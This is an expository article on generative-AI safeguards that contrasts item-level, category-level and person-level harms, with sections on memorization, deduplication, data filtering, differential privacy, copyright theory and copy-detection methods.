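# Item-Level, Category-Level and Person-Level Harms: How Safeguards for Generative AI Differ

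## Three ways to define a forbidden output

Generative models are computer programs that produce new images, text, sound or video in response to a request, or prompt. Developers train them on large collections of material, mostly from the internet. Their outputs can harm people in different ways. A model may reproduce somebody's photograph, produce pornography on a service that bans it, or place a real person in a scene they never agreed to. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures that stop such outputs or make them rarer. Each safeguard depends on a definition of the output it should stop, and these definitions differ even though the outputs are all commonly called "unsafe".

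Five requests to an image generator show the variation:

- A user asks for a famous press photograph by its title, and the generator returns almost the same picture. That picture already exists and somebody owns it. A fresh photograph of the same subject would raise no such complaint.
- A user asks for a nude of nobody in particular. The output copies no existing picture and shows no real person. Any objection is to the kind of picture it is, and the operator of a service for anatomy students might have none.
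- A user asks for a named actor holding a cup of coffee in an advertisement. The picture is new and perfectly decent, but the actor never agreed to advertise the coffee.
- A user asks for a nude of the same actor. Suppose that the service allows nudity and that the actor has agreed to appear in adverts. The request is still objectionable, because neither permission covers the combination.
- A user asks for a film studio's cartoon character on a surfboard. Perhaps nobody ever drew that scene, so there is no original to compare it with, yet the studio owns the character. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image-generation company Midjourney over copyright, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

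### The three tests

These requests involve three units of harm: the single work, the category and the person. For each, we can write a test on an output x.

Item-level harm is the harm an output does by being a copy or near-copy of a particular existing work or record. The item-level definition of a forbidden output uses a list of works r₁ to rₙ, a chosen distance ℓ that is small when two images are alike, and a chosen threshold δ at or below which two images count as the same. An output x is forbidden if ℓ(x, rᵢ) ≤ δ for at least one work on the list.

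*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) applies a test of this form to Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, using its training images as the list. The basic distance is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A generated portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz was 0.031 from a nearly identical photograph in the training set. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the generator returned a recognisable picture of him. Even the four closest training images were more than 0.3 away, so the picture did not count as a copy, although the researchers accepted that it could still harm someone's privacy. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) applies the same criterion to an image model whose training data contained deliberate duplicates, and counts 16,605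 of 50,000 generated samples as copies.

Raw pixels are a crude measure of similarity, however. Nasr and colleagues found that many generated images counted as close only because they shared a grey background, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and took the largest distance between any pair of tiles. Comparing pixels also takes a lot of computation. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours is a list of 786,432 numbers, and the training set held 160 million images. To find near-duplicates among them, the researchers turned each image into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar things lie close together. They used a network called CLIP, which produced 512 numbers per image. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Neural networks can also compute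 embeddings for text, faces and voices.

When judging whether a model memorized a text, the length of the match matters as much as its closeness. A repeated stock phrase is weak evidence, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that only a sufficiently long, verbatim or near-verbatim match is good evidence.

Category-level harm is the harm an output does by falling under a broad description, such as nudity, violence or weapons instructions. The policy contains a description D rather than a list, and x is forbidden if D applies to x. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, give typical descriptions from Google Research. For instance, they define sexually explicit content as graphic sexual acts, realistic sex toys or sexual body parts. A program cannot apply such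 a description directly, so developers usually substitute a score s(x) from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, and forbid x when the score passes a threshold. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, counted an image as nude when the NudeNet detector gave nudity a probability above 0.6.

The description also leaves room for choice. *InGuard* (2026) grades prompts on a pornography scale from 0 to 5, with ordinary swimwear at level 2, lingerie at level 3 and full nudity at level 5. Two operators can both have a policy against pornography while one refuses everything from level 3 up and the other refuses only level 5.

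Person-level harm is the harm an output does by depicting or imitating an identifiable person, or disclosing facts about them, without a right to do so. An output is forbidden if it identifies a person, that person has not consented to the use, and no exception covers the use. A language model's output can meet these conditions without containing a likeness, for example by giving out someone's home address.

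Whether a picture identifies someone depends on its viewers. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed more than a century of court cases and found no objective criterion for identification. They define a likeness as a depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. It need not include a face. In one of their cases, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover showing a model whose face was not visible but whose back, he said, bore his tattoos. The court left it to the jury to decide whether viewers could identify him. An American bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), has a similar test that also applies to voices. It covers new, highly realistic representations that are "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of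 an individual". The bill is not law. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The tests sort the five requests as follows.

| Request | Item-level test | Category-level test | Person-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous photograph | Forbidden if close enough to the original | Allowed, unless its content breaks a policy | Depends on who is in it |
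| Nude of nobody in particular | Allowed | Forbidden where the policy bans nudity | Allowed |
| Named actor in an advert | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden without the actor's consent |
| Nude of the named actor | Allowed | Forbidden where the policy bans nudity | Forbidden without consent to this use |
| Cartoon character in a new scene | Allowed, unless close to a listed drawing | Forbidden where the policy names the character | Allowed |

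The cartoon character fits the scheme worst because of how copyright law protects it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thin from thick protection under US law. A standard product photograph generally has thin protection, so the law forbids near-identical copies but lets anyone else photograph the same product. A well-developed fictional character has thick protection, which applies across stories and formats, including to drawings that do not exist yet. Measuring distance to listed works therefore suits the photograph, while the character needs something closer to a description. *InGuard* gives a set of controlled characters a scale of their own, alongside its scales for pornography and gore.

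### Lists, judges and context

Works are the easiest to list, because an owner can supply a file of each one and the list is finite. An operator can also list people, by name and with reference photographs, but each entry has to cover an unlimited number of possible pictures, and most people are not on any list. For a category such as violent images, an operator can only collect examples, because nobody can list every possible image in advance. Whoever chooses the examples decides part of the policy.

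Characters share this difficulty with categories. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but the model could still produce pictures that resemble him because the set included personal photographs of the sort people take at Disney World.

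The tests also differ in who has authority over them. An engineer can choose δ, but a court decides whether a copy infringes copyright, based on whether the two works are "substantially similar". American courts test this in different ways. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit combines an extrinsic test of objective similarity with an intrinsic test based on an audience's response. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no similarity measure would let a program decide the question for all works, and Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. The threshold in an item-level safeguard therefore only approximates a legal judgement, and it may be too strict or too lax. For categories, the operator or a legislature writes the description. Hao and colleagues call the choice of what to filter "a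 normative governance decision", which seems right, because no measurement could show whether lingerie should be filtered. For people, viewers or a jury decide whether the picture identifies someone, but the person shown decides whether to consent, so an operator needs a way to find out what they decided.

Under all three tests, the same output can be forbidden in one setting and allowed in another. Even a close copy may be lawful under fair use, an American exception that can cover criticism, research and parody. Bogen and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the output alone whether the exception applies, since much depends on what the user does with it. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability. Categories depend on context because the operator writes the policy for a particular use. A realistic image of a wound may be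 acceptable in a surgical training tool but not in a children's app.

Context matters most for the person-level test, whose wording includes consent and exceptions. The NO FAKES bill would exclude news reporting, parody and criticism, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA adds that these exclusions do not apply when a replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Under this bill, a satirist could thus defend a fake advert with the actor's face, but could not defend the nude on the same ground. Bariach and colleagues observe that most harms from a likeness arise when somebody distributes it, because the user who made the picture knows that it is artificial. A program that receives only x can compute a distance or a score, but cannot determine whether the actor signed a contract or where the user will post the picture.

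### How generators and detectors work

Most of the controlled evidence on safeguards comes from diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get √aₜ·x + √(1−aₜ)·ε, where aₜ goes from 1 at step t = 0, when the mixture is all image, to 0 at the last step, when it is all noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture.

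To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, over many steps, until a picture remains. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the prompt influences this prediction through an embedding. A function called the denoiser then uses the predicted noise to compute a provisional estimate of the finished image. Kim and colleagues define the ideal estimate as an average of all the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one, weighted by how likely each one is. This average is blurry at first, because many images are still possible, and sharpens as the noise is removed. A safeguard can alter the estimate while the picture is still forming.

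Most language models instead write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During this process, only the beginning of the answer exists, so there is no blurred version of the whole to correct.

Detectors and many other safeguards end by comparing a score with a threshold. They can flag a harmless output or prompt (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative), and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other. An average error rate can also hide where the errors fall. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) reports that a simple classifier on text embeddings missed 5.5% of unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27% of harmless terms from neighbouring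 subjects such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies. People who write about those subjects would have harmless terms flagged about eight times as often as everyone else.

### Four places to intervene

The earliest safeguards act on the training data. Developers can leave out explicit pictures or reduce the number of duplicates, which make a model more likely to copy its training images. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) tests removing near-duplicates with SSCD, an embedding for detecting copies. A model trained on data with near-duplicates removed at a similarity threshold of 0.5 produced about one-fifth as many potentially memorized images as a model trained on data with only exact duplicates removed.

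Developers can change a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by further training or direct editing, so that the model no longer produces certain outputs. Other safeguards leave the weights alone and act during generation, by correcting the denoiser's estimate at some steps or changing the probabilities of tokens. Outside the model, an input filter can check the prompt before generation starts, and an output filter can check the result before the user receives it.

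Hao and colleagues regard filters as the more agile option, since changes to data or weights may require new data, expensive filtering or retraining. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter blocking Spiderman must contain information about what Spiderman looks like, so a company could delete the character from its model and still have that information elsewhere in its system. This may not matter to a film studio, but a person who has asked a company to delete all data about them could well object.

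### One procedure for three units

Developers have mostly built separate safeguards for works, categories and people. Kim and colleagues propose one method for all three. It steers a diffusion model away from a collection of example images, called a negation set, without retraining. The set can contain unsafe images, copyrighted images or private photographs, and the procedure is the same for each. The underlying theory starts from a function that equals 1 for every unsafe image and 0 for every safe one. Someone has to supply that function, and the examples do so approximately.

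Safeguards of this type use harm-agnostic suppression, in which only the examples or words change from one harm to the next. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models that generate text by diffusion, and assumes that the training data divide cleanly into a large safe part and a small unsafe one. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses words instead of example images. Its library of harmful concepts contains the single word "nudity" for one task and a character's name for another.

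A single suppression procedure for all three units of harm would have to block the copy of the press photograph but allow other pictures of the same event. It would also have to block nudes unlike any of its examples, and block the actor's advert if the actor has refused but allow it if the actor has agreed.

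## How models learn to reproduce works, categories and people

Some of these safeguards would be unnecessary if the model had never learned to produce the forbidden output. Whether a developer can prevent that depends on where the ability comes from. A model usually learns to copy a photograph because the training data contain it many times. It learns a face from many different photographs of one person. It can sometimes produce a forbidden kind of picture by combining elements that are harmless separately.

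### Copies come from repetition

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that a diffusion model that performed its training task perfectly could only output its training images. The ideal denoiser, as explained earlier, averages the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one. With a finite training set x₁ to x_N, those are the training images, and the average has an exact formula: for a noisy image y at noise level σ, each xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The images nearest to y get the most weight, and as σ falls the average approaches the single nearest one. Real networks make new images because they fall short of this ideal.

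How much a model copies its training images depends partly on how many it has. Dodson and colleagues trained one model on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on only 1,000 of them. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of the pictures from the 1,000-image model were copies, and none from the 50,000-image model. The researchers then swapped the two networks for part of the generation process. Using the 50,000-image network only at middle noise levels cut the other model's copies to zero, and the opposite swap raised the 50,000-image model's copies to 92.2%. Swaps at the highest or lowest noise levels changed almost nothing. Training the network less at the middle levels reduced copying substantially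 without spoiling the pictures.

Repetition has a similar effect on a single image. An image that occurs m times in the training set enters the weighted average m times, so it has m times the weight. *From Modes to Memories* measures the result by the critical noise level, which is the highest noise level σ at which the model retains a training image. To test a given σ, the researchers set the denoiser to that level, give it the image, and feed its output back into it up to 50 times. The model retains the image if the output stays close to the original. An ordinary image drifts away from the original even at low settings, whereas a memorized one comes back nearly unchanged at settings meant for very noisy inputs.

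The experiment compared two CIFAR-10 models of the same design. One was trained on a set in which 64 images appeared between 2 and 800 times each, and the other on a set without duplicates. In the model trained with duplicates, the median critical noise level was 0.142 for images that appeared once and 0.137 for images not in its training set. For images that appeared 8 times or more, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43. The same images scored between 0.12 and 0.27 in the model trained without duplicates, so repetition caused the higher levels, not some peculiarity of the images.

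Repetition beyond eight copies had little further effect, as going from 8 copies to 800 raised the critical noise level by only 38%. According to the paper's theory, an ideal denoiser retains an image up to a noise level of about σ = d/√(2 ln(1/θ)), where θ is the image's small share of the training data and d is the distance to its only neighbour. Because the level depends on θ only through a logarithm, the formula predicts a rise of roughly 45% from 8 copies to 800, which is not far from the measured 38%. It predicts a rise of about 11% from one copy to eight, but the measured level rose sevenfold. The formula describes a denoiser that already fits every training image perfectly. A real network apparently does not retain an ordinary image until the image has appeared several times in training, after which the formula is fairly accurate.

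The corresponding safeguard is deduplication, which removes repeated examples from the training data. Judging by these numbers, it probably has to be thorough. Cutting 800 copies to eight would make the model reproduce the image less often, but the model would still retain it. Developers also have to catch near-duplicates, such as cropped or resized versions.

The distance d in the formula suggests a gap in this safeguard, because a model can memorise an image that appears only once if it is unlike anything else in the training set. To test this, the researchers added pictures from other collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 100,000 samples from each model. The samples included copies only of pictures that appeared about eight times or more in the training set, whatever their source. But the critical noise level flagged coloured handwritten digits, the most unusual additions, even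 when they appeared only once. Among the added pictures that never appeared in the samples, it flagged 88.2% of the digits and 25.6% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A copyright owner may not mind if a model memorises an image that no user ever sees, but the subject of an unusual private photograph has more reason to object, especially if anyone can download the model.

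### A face comes from many pictures

A model can learn a person's face even if no picture is repeated in its training data. Photographs of a politician differ in pose, clothing and background, but they show the same face and their captions include the same name. Learning to link the name to the face lowers the network's error on all of these photographs, while learning the details of one photograph lowers it only on that photograph. This is how a generator can produce a recognisable image of Barack Obama that does not closely resemble any training image.

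In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many pictures a model must be trained on to gain this ability, which they call imitation. Testing this directly would mean training a series of models, each with a different number of pictures of one person, which they estimated would cost about $10 million for somebody with 100,000 pictures. Instead, they compared different people and artists within existing versions of Stable Diffusion, using 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical art styles and 400 modern ones.

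For each name, they first searched the training captions. Only about 60% of the pictures whose caption gave a name showed that person or style, so they used face or style embeddings to check the pictures against up to ten reference images. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and computed their average similarity to the training pictures. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical algorithm to find the number at which the similarity scores jumped, which they call the imitation threshold.

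| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The study puts the threshold for imitation at 200 to 600 images and concludes that the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, although its own thresholds for classical styles are below 200. People's judgements fit the thresholds fairly well. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases. For styles the agreement was 95%, but only one art expert rated the 20 styles.

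A threshold for a group does not protect every member. The model imitated the actor Thandiwe Newton well, although only 172 training pictures were captioned with that name. Another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie". The model drew Cacee Cobb poorly even though she had 706 pictures, but she was alone in only six of them. Verma and colleagues suspect that solo pictures also explain why politicians have a lower threshold than celebrities, since the less photographed politicians had about twice as many. Their method assumes that every picture contributes equally and that nothing else varies with the number of pictures. Cobb's case shows that the first assumption is only approximate. The second is also doubtful, because famous people probably have clearer portraits and better captions too.

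The obvious safeguard is to limit the number of training pictures per person. A limit of 100 would be below every face threshold in the table, but concluding that it would work is an extrapolation, because Verma and colleagues compared different people in finished models and never removed anyone's pictures. To enforce the limit, a developer would have to find each person under every name and spelling in billions of images, which in practice means running face recognition on the whole training set. The limit would also apply only to the original training. Anyone able to train the model further can teach it a particular face from a small set of photographs, a case that Verma and colleagues did not study.

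### Forbidden content from permitted parts

An image generator can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned about astronauts, horses and riding from separate pictures. The same ability weakens category filtering, the removal of a whole kind of content from the training data. Even if the filter removes every example, the model may still be able to produce that content by combining concepts it learned from the remaining data.

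The most serious case is child sexual abuse material. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, explain that a model might produce such images even if its training data contained none, provided the data included both adult sexual content and images of children. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing all images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations.

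Creţu and colleagues tested this filter with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of such pictures in a training set of billions. They then trained models on filtered data, which made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. They conclude that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when anyone can download the weights. Using a stand-in keeps the research lawful and ethical but leaves some doubt about how closely the real case would match these results.

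The filter also made permitted outputs worse. The models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and were less likely to show young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother". A more drastic filter can be more effective. Creţu and colleagues recount that the developers of an earlier model removed all pictures of people and then could not get it to draw any person, but few customers would want such a generator. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed only images that a classifier had scored as highly explicit, and other researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexual content.

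Filtering has worked better for some kinds of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon, and tested them with questions on related but less dangerous knowledge. The strict version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier read the documents that the list had flagged in the final stage and cleared almost half of them, which showed that the strict version had been discarding a good deal of harmless science. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

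Models trained on the filtered text scored no better than chance on one form of the test, in which they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology. But they could use the answer when a prompt included a passage containing it or when they had a search tool.

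Filtering training data can work for weapons biology, but other researchers have found that filtering toxic language sometimes left models easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Laboratory facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a model that has not read those documents cannot easily guess them, but it can form an insult from ordinary words. This explanation also fits the image results, since a generator can often build a forbidden scene from common shapes and subjects. Category filtering therefore looks most promising for categories that depend on rare facts and least promising for nudity or violence.

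### Differential privacy and its unit

Deduplication, limits per person and category filters all lack a guarantee. Differential privacy provides one. It limits how much any single record in the training data can affect the trained model. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

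Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

E could be the set of all models that reproduce a certain photograph. If D contains the photograph and D′ does not, the probability on the right is normally tiny, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a picture it wasn't trained on. With ε = 2, adding the photograph to the data can raise that probability to at most e² (about 7.4) times its original value, plus δ, which developers keep very small. To achieve this, the training program limits how far each record can move the weights at each step and then adds random noise.

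Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a one-billion-parameter Google language model with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It produced no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

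This protection made the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of what the two models write, and reports average scores on its science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Some loss is still expected, because the procedure cannot distinguish an obscure fact from a secret when each appears in only one document, and it limits the influence of both.

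The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers included some documents up to seven times. Each repetition counts as a separate record, as does each piece of a long document. For a short document that appears seven times, the bound on ε becomes 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose that a developer trains an image generator with ε = 2 per photograph and, for simplicity, δ = 0. The training set includes 50 photographs of one woman. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset without one of her photographs, and so on down to D₅₀, which has none. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so we can apply the definition 50 times:

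Pr[A(D₀) ∈ E] ≤ e² · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ E] ≤ e⁴ · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ E] ≤ … ≤ e¹⁰⁰ · Pr[A(D₅₀) ∈ E].

The woman's ε is therefore 100. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and no probability can exceed 1, the bound rules out almost nothing. This is a worst case, and the real effect of her photographs may be far smaller. Still, the imitation results suggest that the weakness matters, because a model learns a face from features that hundreds of photographs share, and limiting the influence of each photograph still allows this.

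To bring her ε down to 2 this way, the developer would need ε = 0.04 per photograph and would have to add much more noise. The developer could instead treat all of one person's photographs as a single record, but would then have to know who is in each picture, and a group photograph would belong to several records.

A category has no comparable guarantee, even if we treat all of its examples as one record. Suppose that D includes nudes and D′ is the same dataset without them. Differential privacy would then ensure that a model trained on D behaves much like one trained on D′, which the developer could achieve more easily by deleting the nudes. But a model trained on D′ may still assemble nudes from other pictures, so the probability on the right of the inequality need not be small, and limiting the ratio does little to prevent them. The guarantee works for a single photograph because a model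 trained without it is very unlikely to reproduce it by accident.

### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Differential privacy seems to suit works best, since an owner can point to a specific record. Several researchers have therefore proposed it, or something like it, to protect against copyright infringement. They argue that a model has not copied a work if it would have been about as likely to produce the same output without training on that work.

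Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a looser condition, near access-freeness. For each protected work C, it assumes a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

With k = 10, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce something close to C. If the safe model's probability of doing so is 2⁻²⁰⁰, the model's is at most 2⁻¹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The condition restricts only outputs, so a network whose weights contained the whole training set could be near access-free if it never output anything resembling a protected work, although it would violate differential privacy. Vyas and colleagues think this suits copyright, because reproducing a few bits of a novel is not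 infringement, whereas leaking a few bits about a medical record can be a serious breach of privacy.

They also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the data so that each work is in only one half, and trains models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If only q₁ has memorized a passage, q₂ gives it a very low probability, and the combined model normally does too. For a given prompt, k depends on how much the two models agree. If half of their probability overlaps, k is at most 1, so the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy as the safe one.

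*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects that these conditions measure the wrong thing. Copyright protects original expression, but it deliberately leaves ideas and facts free to use, permits fair use, and expires. A rule that limits the influence of a work as a whole therefore restricts much that the law allows and even encourages. Such a rule can also be too lenient, because a model trained without a work can still learn its protected expression from another work in the training data that quotes or adapts it.

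Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but considers that a straw man. A mathematical condition could still be sufficient to prevent copying, but Cohen finds that near access-freeness is not. Suppose a training procedure stores a table linking a summary of each work's ideas to the work itself, and a certain book appears only in the first half of the data. A user enters the book's summary. Model q₁, trained on that half, returns the book with certainty and gives every other output zero probability. Model q₂, trained on the other half, gives the book a tiny probability. The combined model takes the smaller probability for each output, which is tiny for the book and zero for everything else, then rescales, so it returns the book every time. This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because q₁ and q₂ barely overlap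 on this prompt and k is therefore enormous.

Fixing k at a low value for all prompts does not solve the problem either. Each answer can still reveal up to k bits, and Cohen proves that for some models a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the entire training set. These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings. Cohen also raises a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

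Cohen's alternative considers the user as well as the model. A user is blameless to a degree β if their chance of copying a protected work would be at most β with a model trained without that work. Cohen proves that a differentially private model keeps the copying risk for such a user below about e^ε · N · β, where N is the number of protected works that the training data draw on and δ is negligible. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a one-in-ten risk needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a careful person can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

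The proof also requires what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any protected work. Licensed copies and parodies count towards the limit, and two drawings of a studio's cartoon character would exceed it. A work that appears in several items raises the same problem as the woman with 50 photographs. Ordinary deduplication cannot meet the condition, because two items can share protected expression without looking alike. Cohen thinks experts could assemble a golden dataset of some tens of thousands of items, enough to adapt an existing model, but calls the approach hopeless for training a large model from scratch.

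## Detecting and preventing copies of particular works

Developers cannot clean a large model's training data thoroughly enough to prevent all memorization, so operators also look for copies while the model is in use. If they have the protected works on file, they can compare each output with them. If not, they can look for signs during generation that the model is reproducing a training image.

### Comparing outputs with a reference set

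A reference set is the stored works, or codes computed from them, against which a detector compares an output. An ordinary file hash is a code that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little. One common version has four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and turn it grey.
2. Describe it as a mixture of light-and-dark patterns, from coarse to fine.
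3. Keep the strengths of the 64 coarsest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The hash is a string of 64 bits. Hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 places, so a detector might count ten differences or fewer as a match. A picture still matches after resizing, compression and most recolouring, because the first steps of hashing discard colour and fine detail. Matching fails when somebody crops, rotates or mirrors the picture, because this moves the patterns. Platforms also use such hashes to match known intimate images.

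Copy-detection embeddings are more robust to cropping. In 2022, Pizzi and colleagues built SSCD, the embedding mentioned earlier, by training a network on images and altered versions of them, such as crops, recoloured copies and copies with overlaid text. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its altered versions closer together and those of different images further apart. The detector compares two images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

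In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested SSCD on 1,500 generated images that they had labelled by hand. Some were verbatim copies of training images, some were template copies (which keep the composition but vary the details), and the rest were not copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SSCD caught 99.7% of the verbatim copies and 99.3% of the template copies. A measure called MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions, caught 98.6% and 85.6%.

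These rates assume that the operator already knows the right threshold. Researchers usually count a similarity above 0.7 as a verbatim copy and one above 0.5 as a template copy. With these thresholds, SSCD correctly classified only 66% of the images when distinguishing template copies from non-copies. Its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the errors probably came from the choice of threshold. SSCD also missed some copies that were nearly identical to the original except in one small region.

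For text, the simplest comparison uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program stores every run of, say, eight words from each protected text and looks for the same runs in the output. This finds passages that have been shortened or moved, but a single changed word breaks up to eight runs, and a paraphrase may share none with the original. A smaller n catches more edited copies but also flags more stock phrases.

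Longest-match methods look for long shared passages instead. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed one for whole books in *Extracting books from production language models*. Their program finds the longest run of words that the output shares with the book, then searches the text on either side in the same way. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words divided by the length of the book. The program still detects copies with small edits, but it can miss passages that appear in a different order and would miss a paraphrase.

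The best-known deployed system of this kind is YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007. Rights holders supply reference files, and YouTube compares uploads with audio and video fingerprints computed from those files. When it finds a match, it follows the instructions the owner gave in advance, either to block the video, collect its advertising income or only track its audience. Uploaders can dispute the claim if they have a licence or rely on an exception such as fair use. People decide whether the use is allowed, because a fingerprint match establishes only that two files share material.

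An image or music generator could use a similar system, but it would face two difficulties. YouTube gives direct access mainly to owners of large catalogues, so a photographer with one famous picture would need another way to register it. The system would also have to recognize new versions of a work, because a generator can produce a redrawn photograph or a song in a new voice, whereas most infringing uploads contain the original recording.

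### Signs of memorization during generation

Some detectors need no reference set. They use the way in which text-to-image models follow a prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_∅). The program then combines the two as

ε_∅ + w(ε_c − ε_∅),

where w is usually well above 1 and exaggerates the influence of the prompt. In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that the difference ε_c − ε_∅ is unusually large when the prompt is a memorized one, meaning that it leads the model to reproduce a training image. An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, while a memorized one pulls generation towards a particular picture. Their detector measures the length of this difference, often called the text-conditional noise signal, and flags the prompt if it is above a threshold. Jeon and colleagues improved the signal in 2025 by also measuring how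 sharply the probabilities curve around the image, which takes much more computation.

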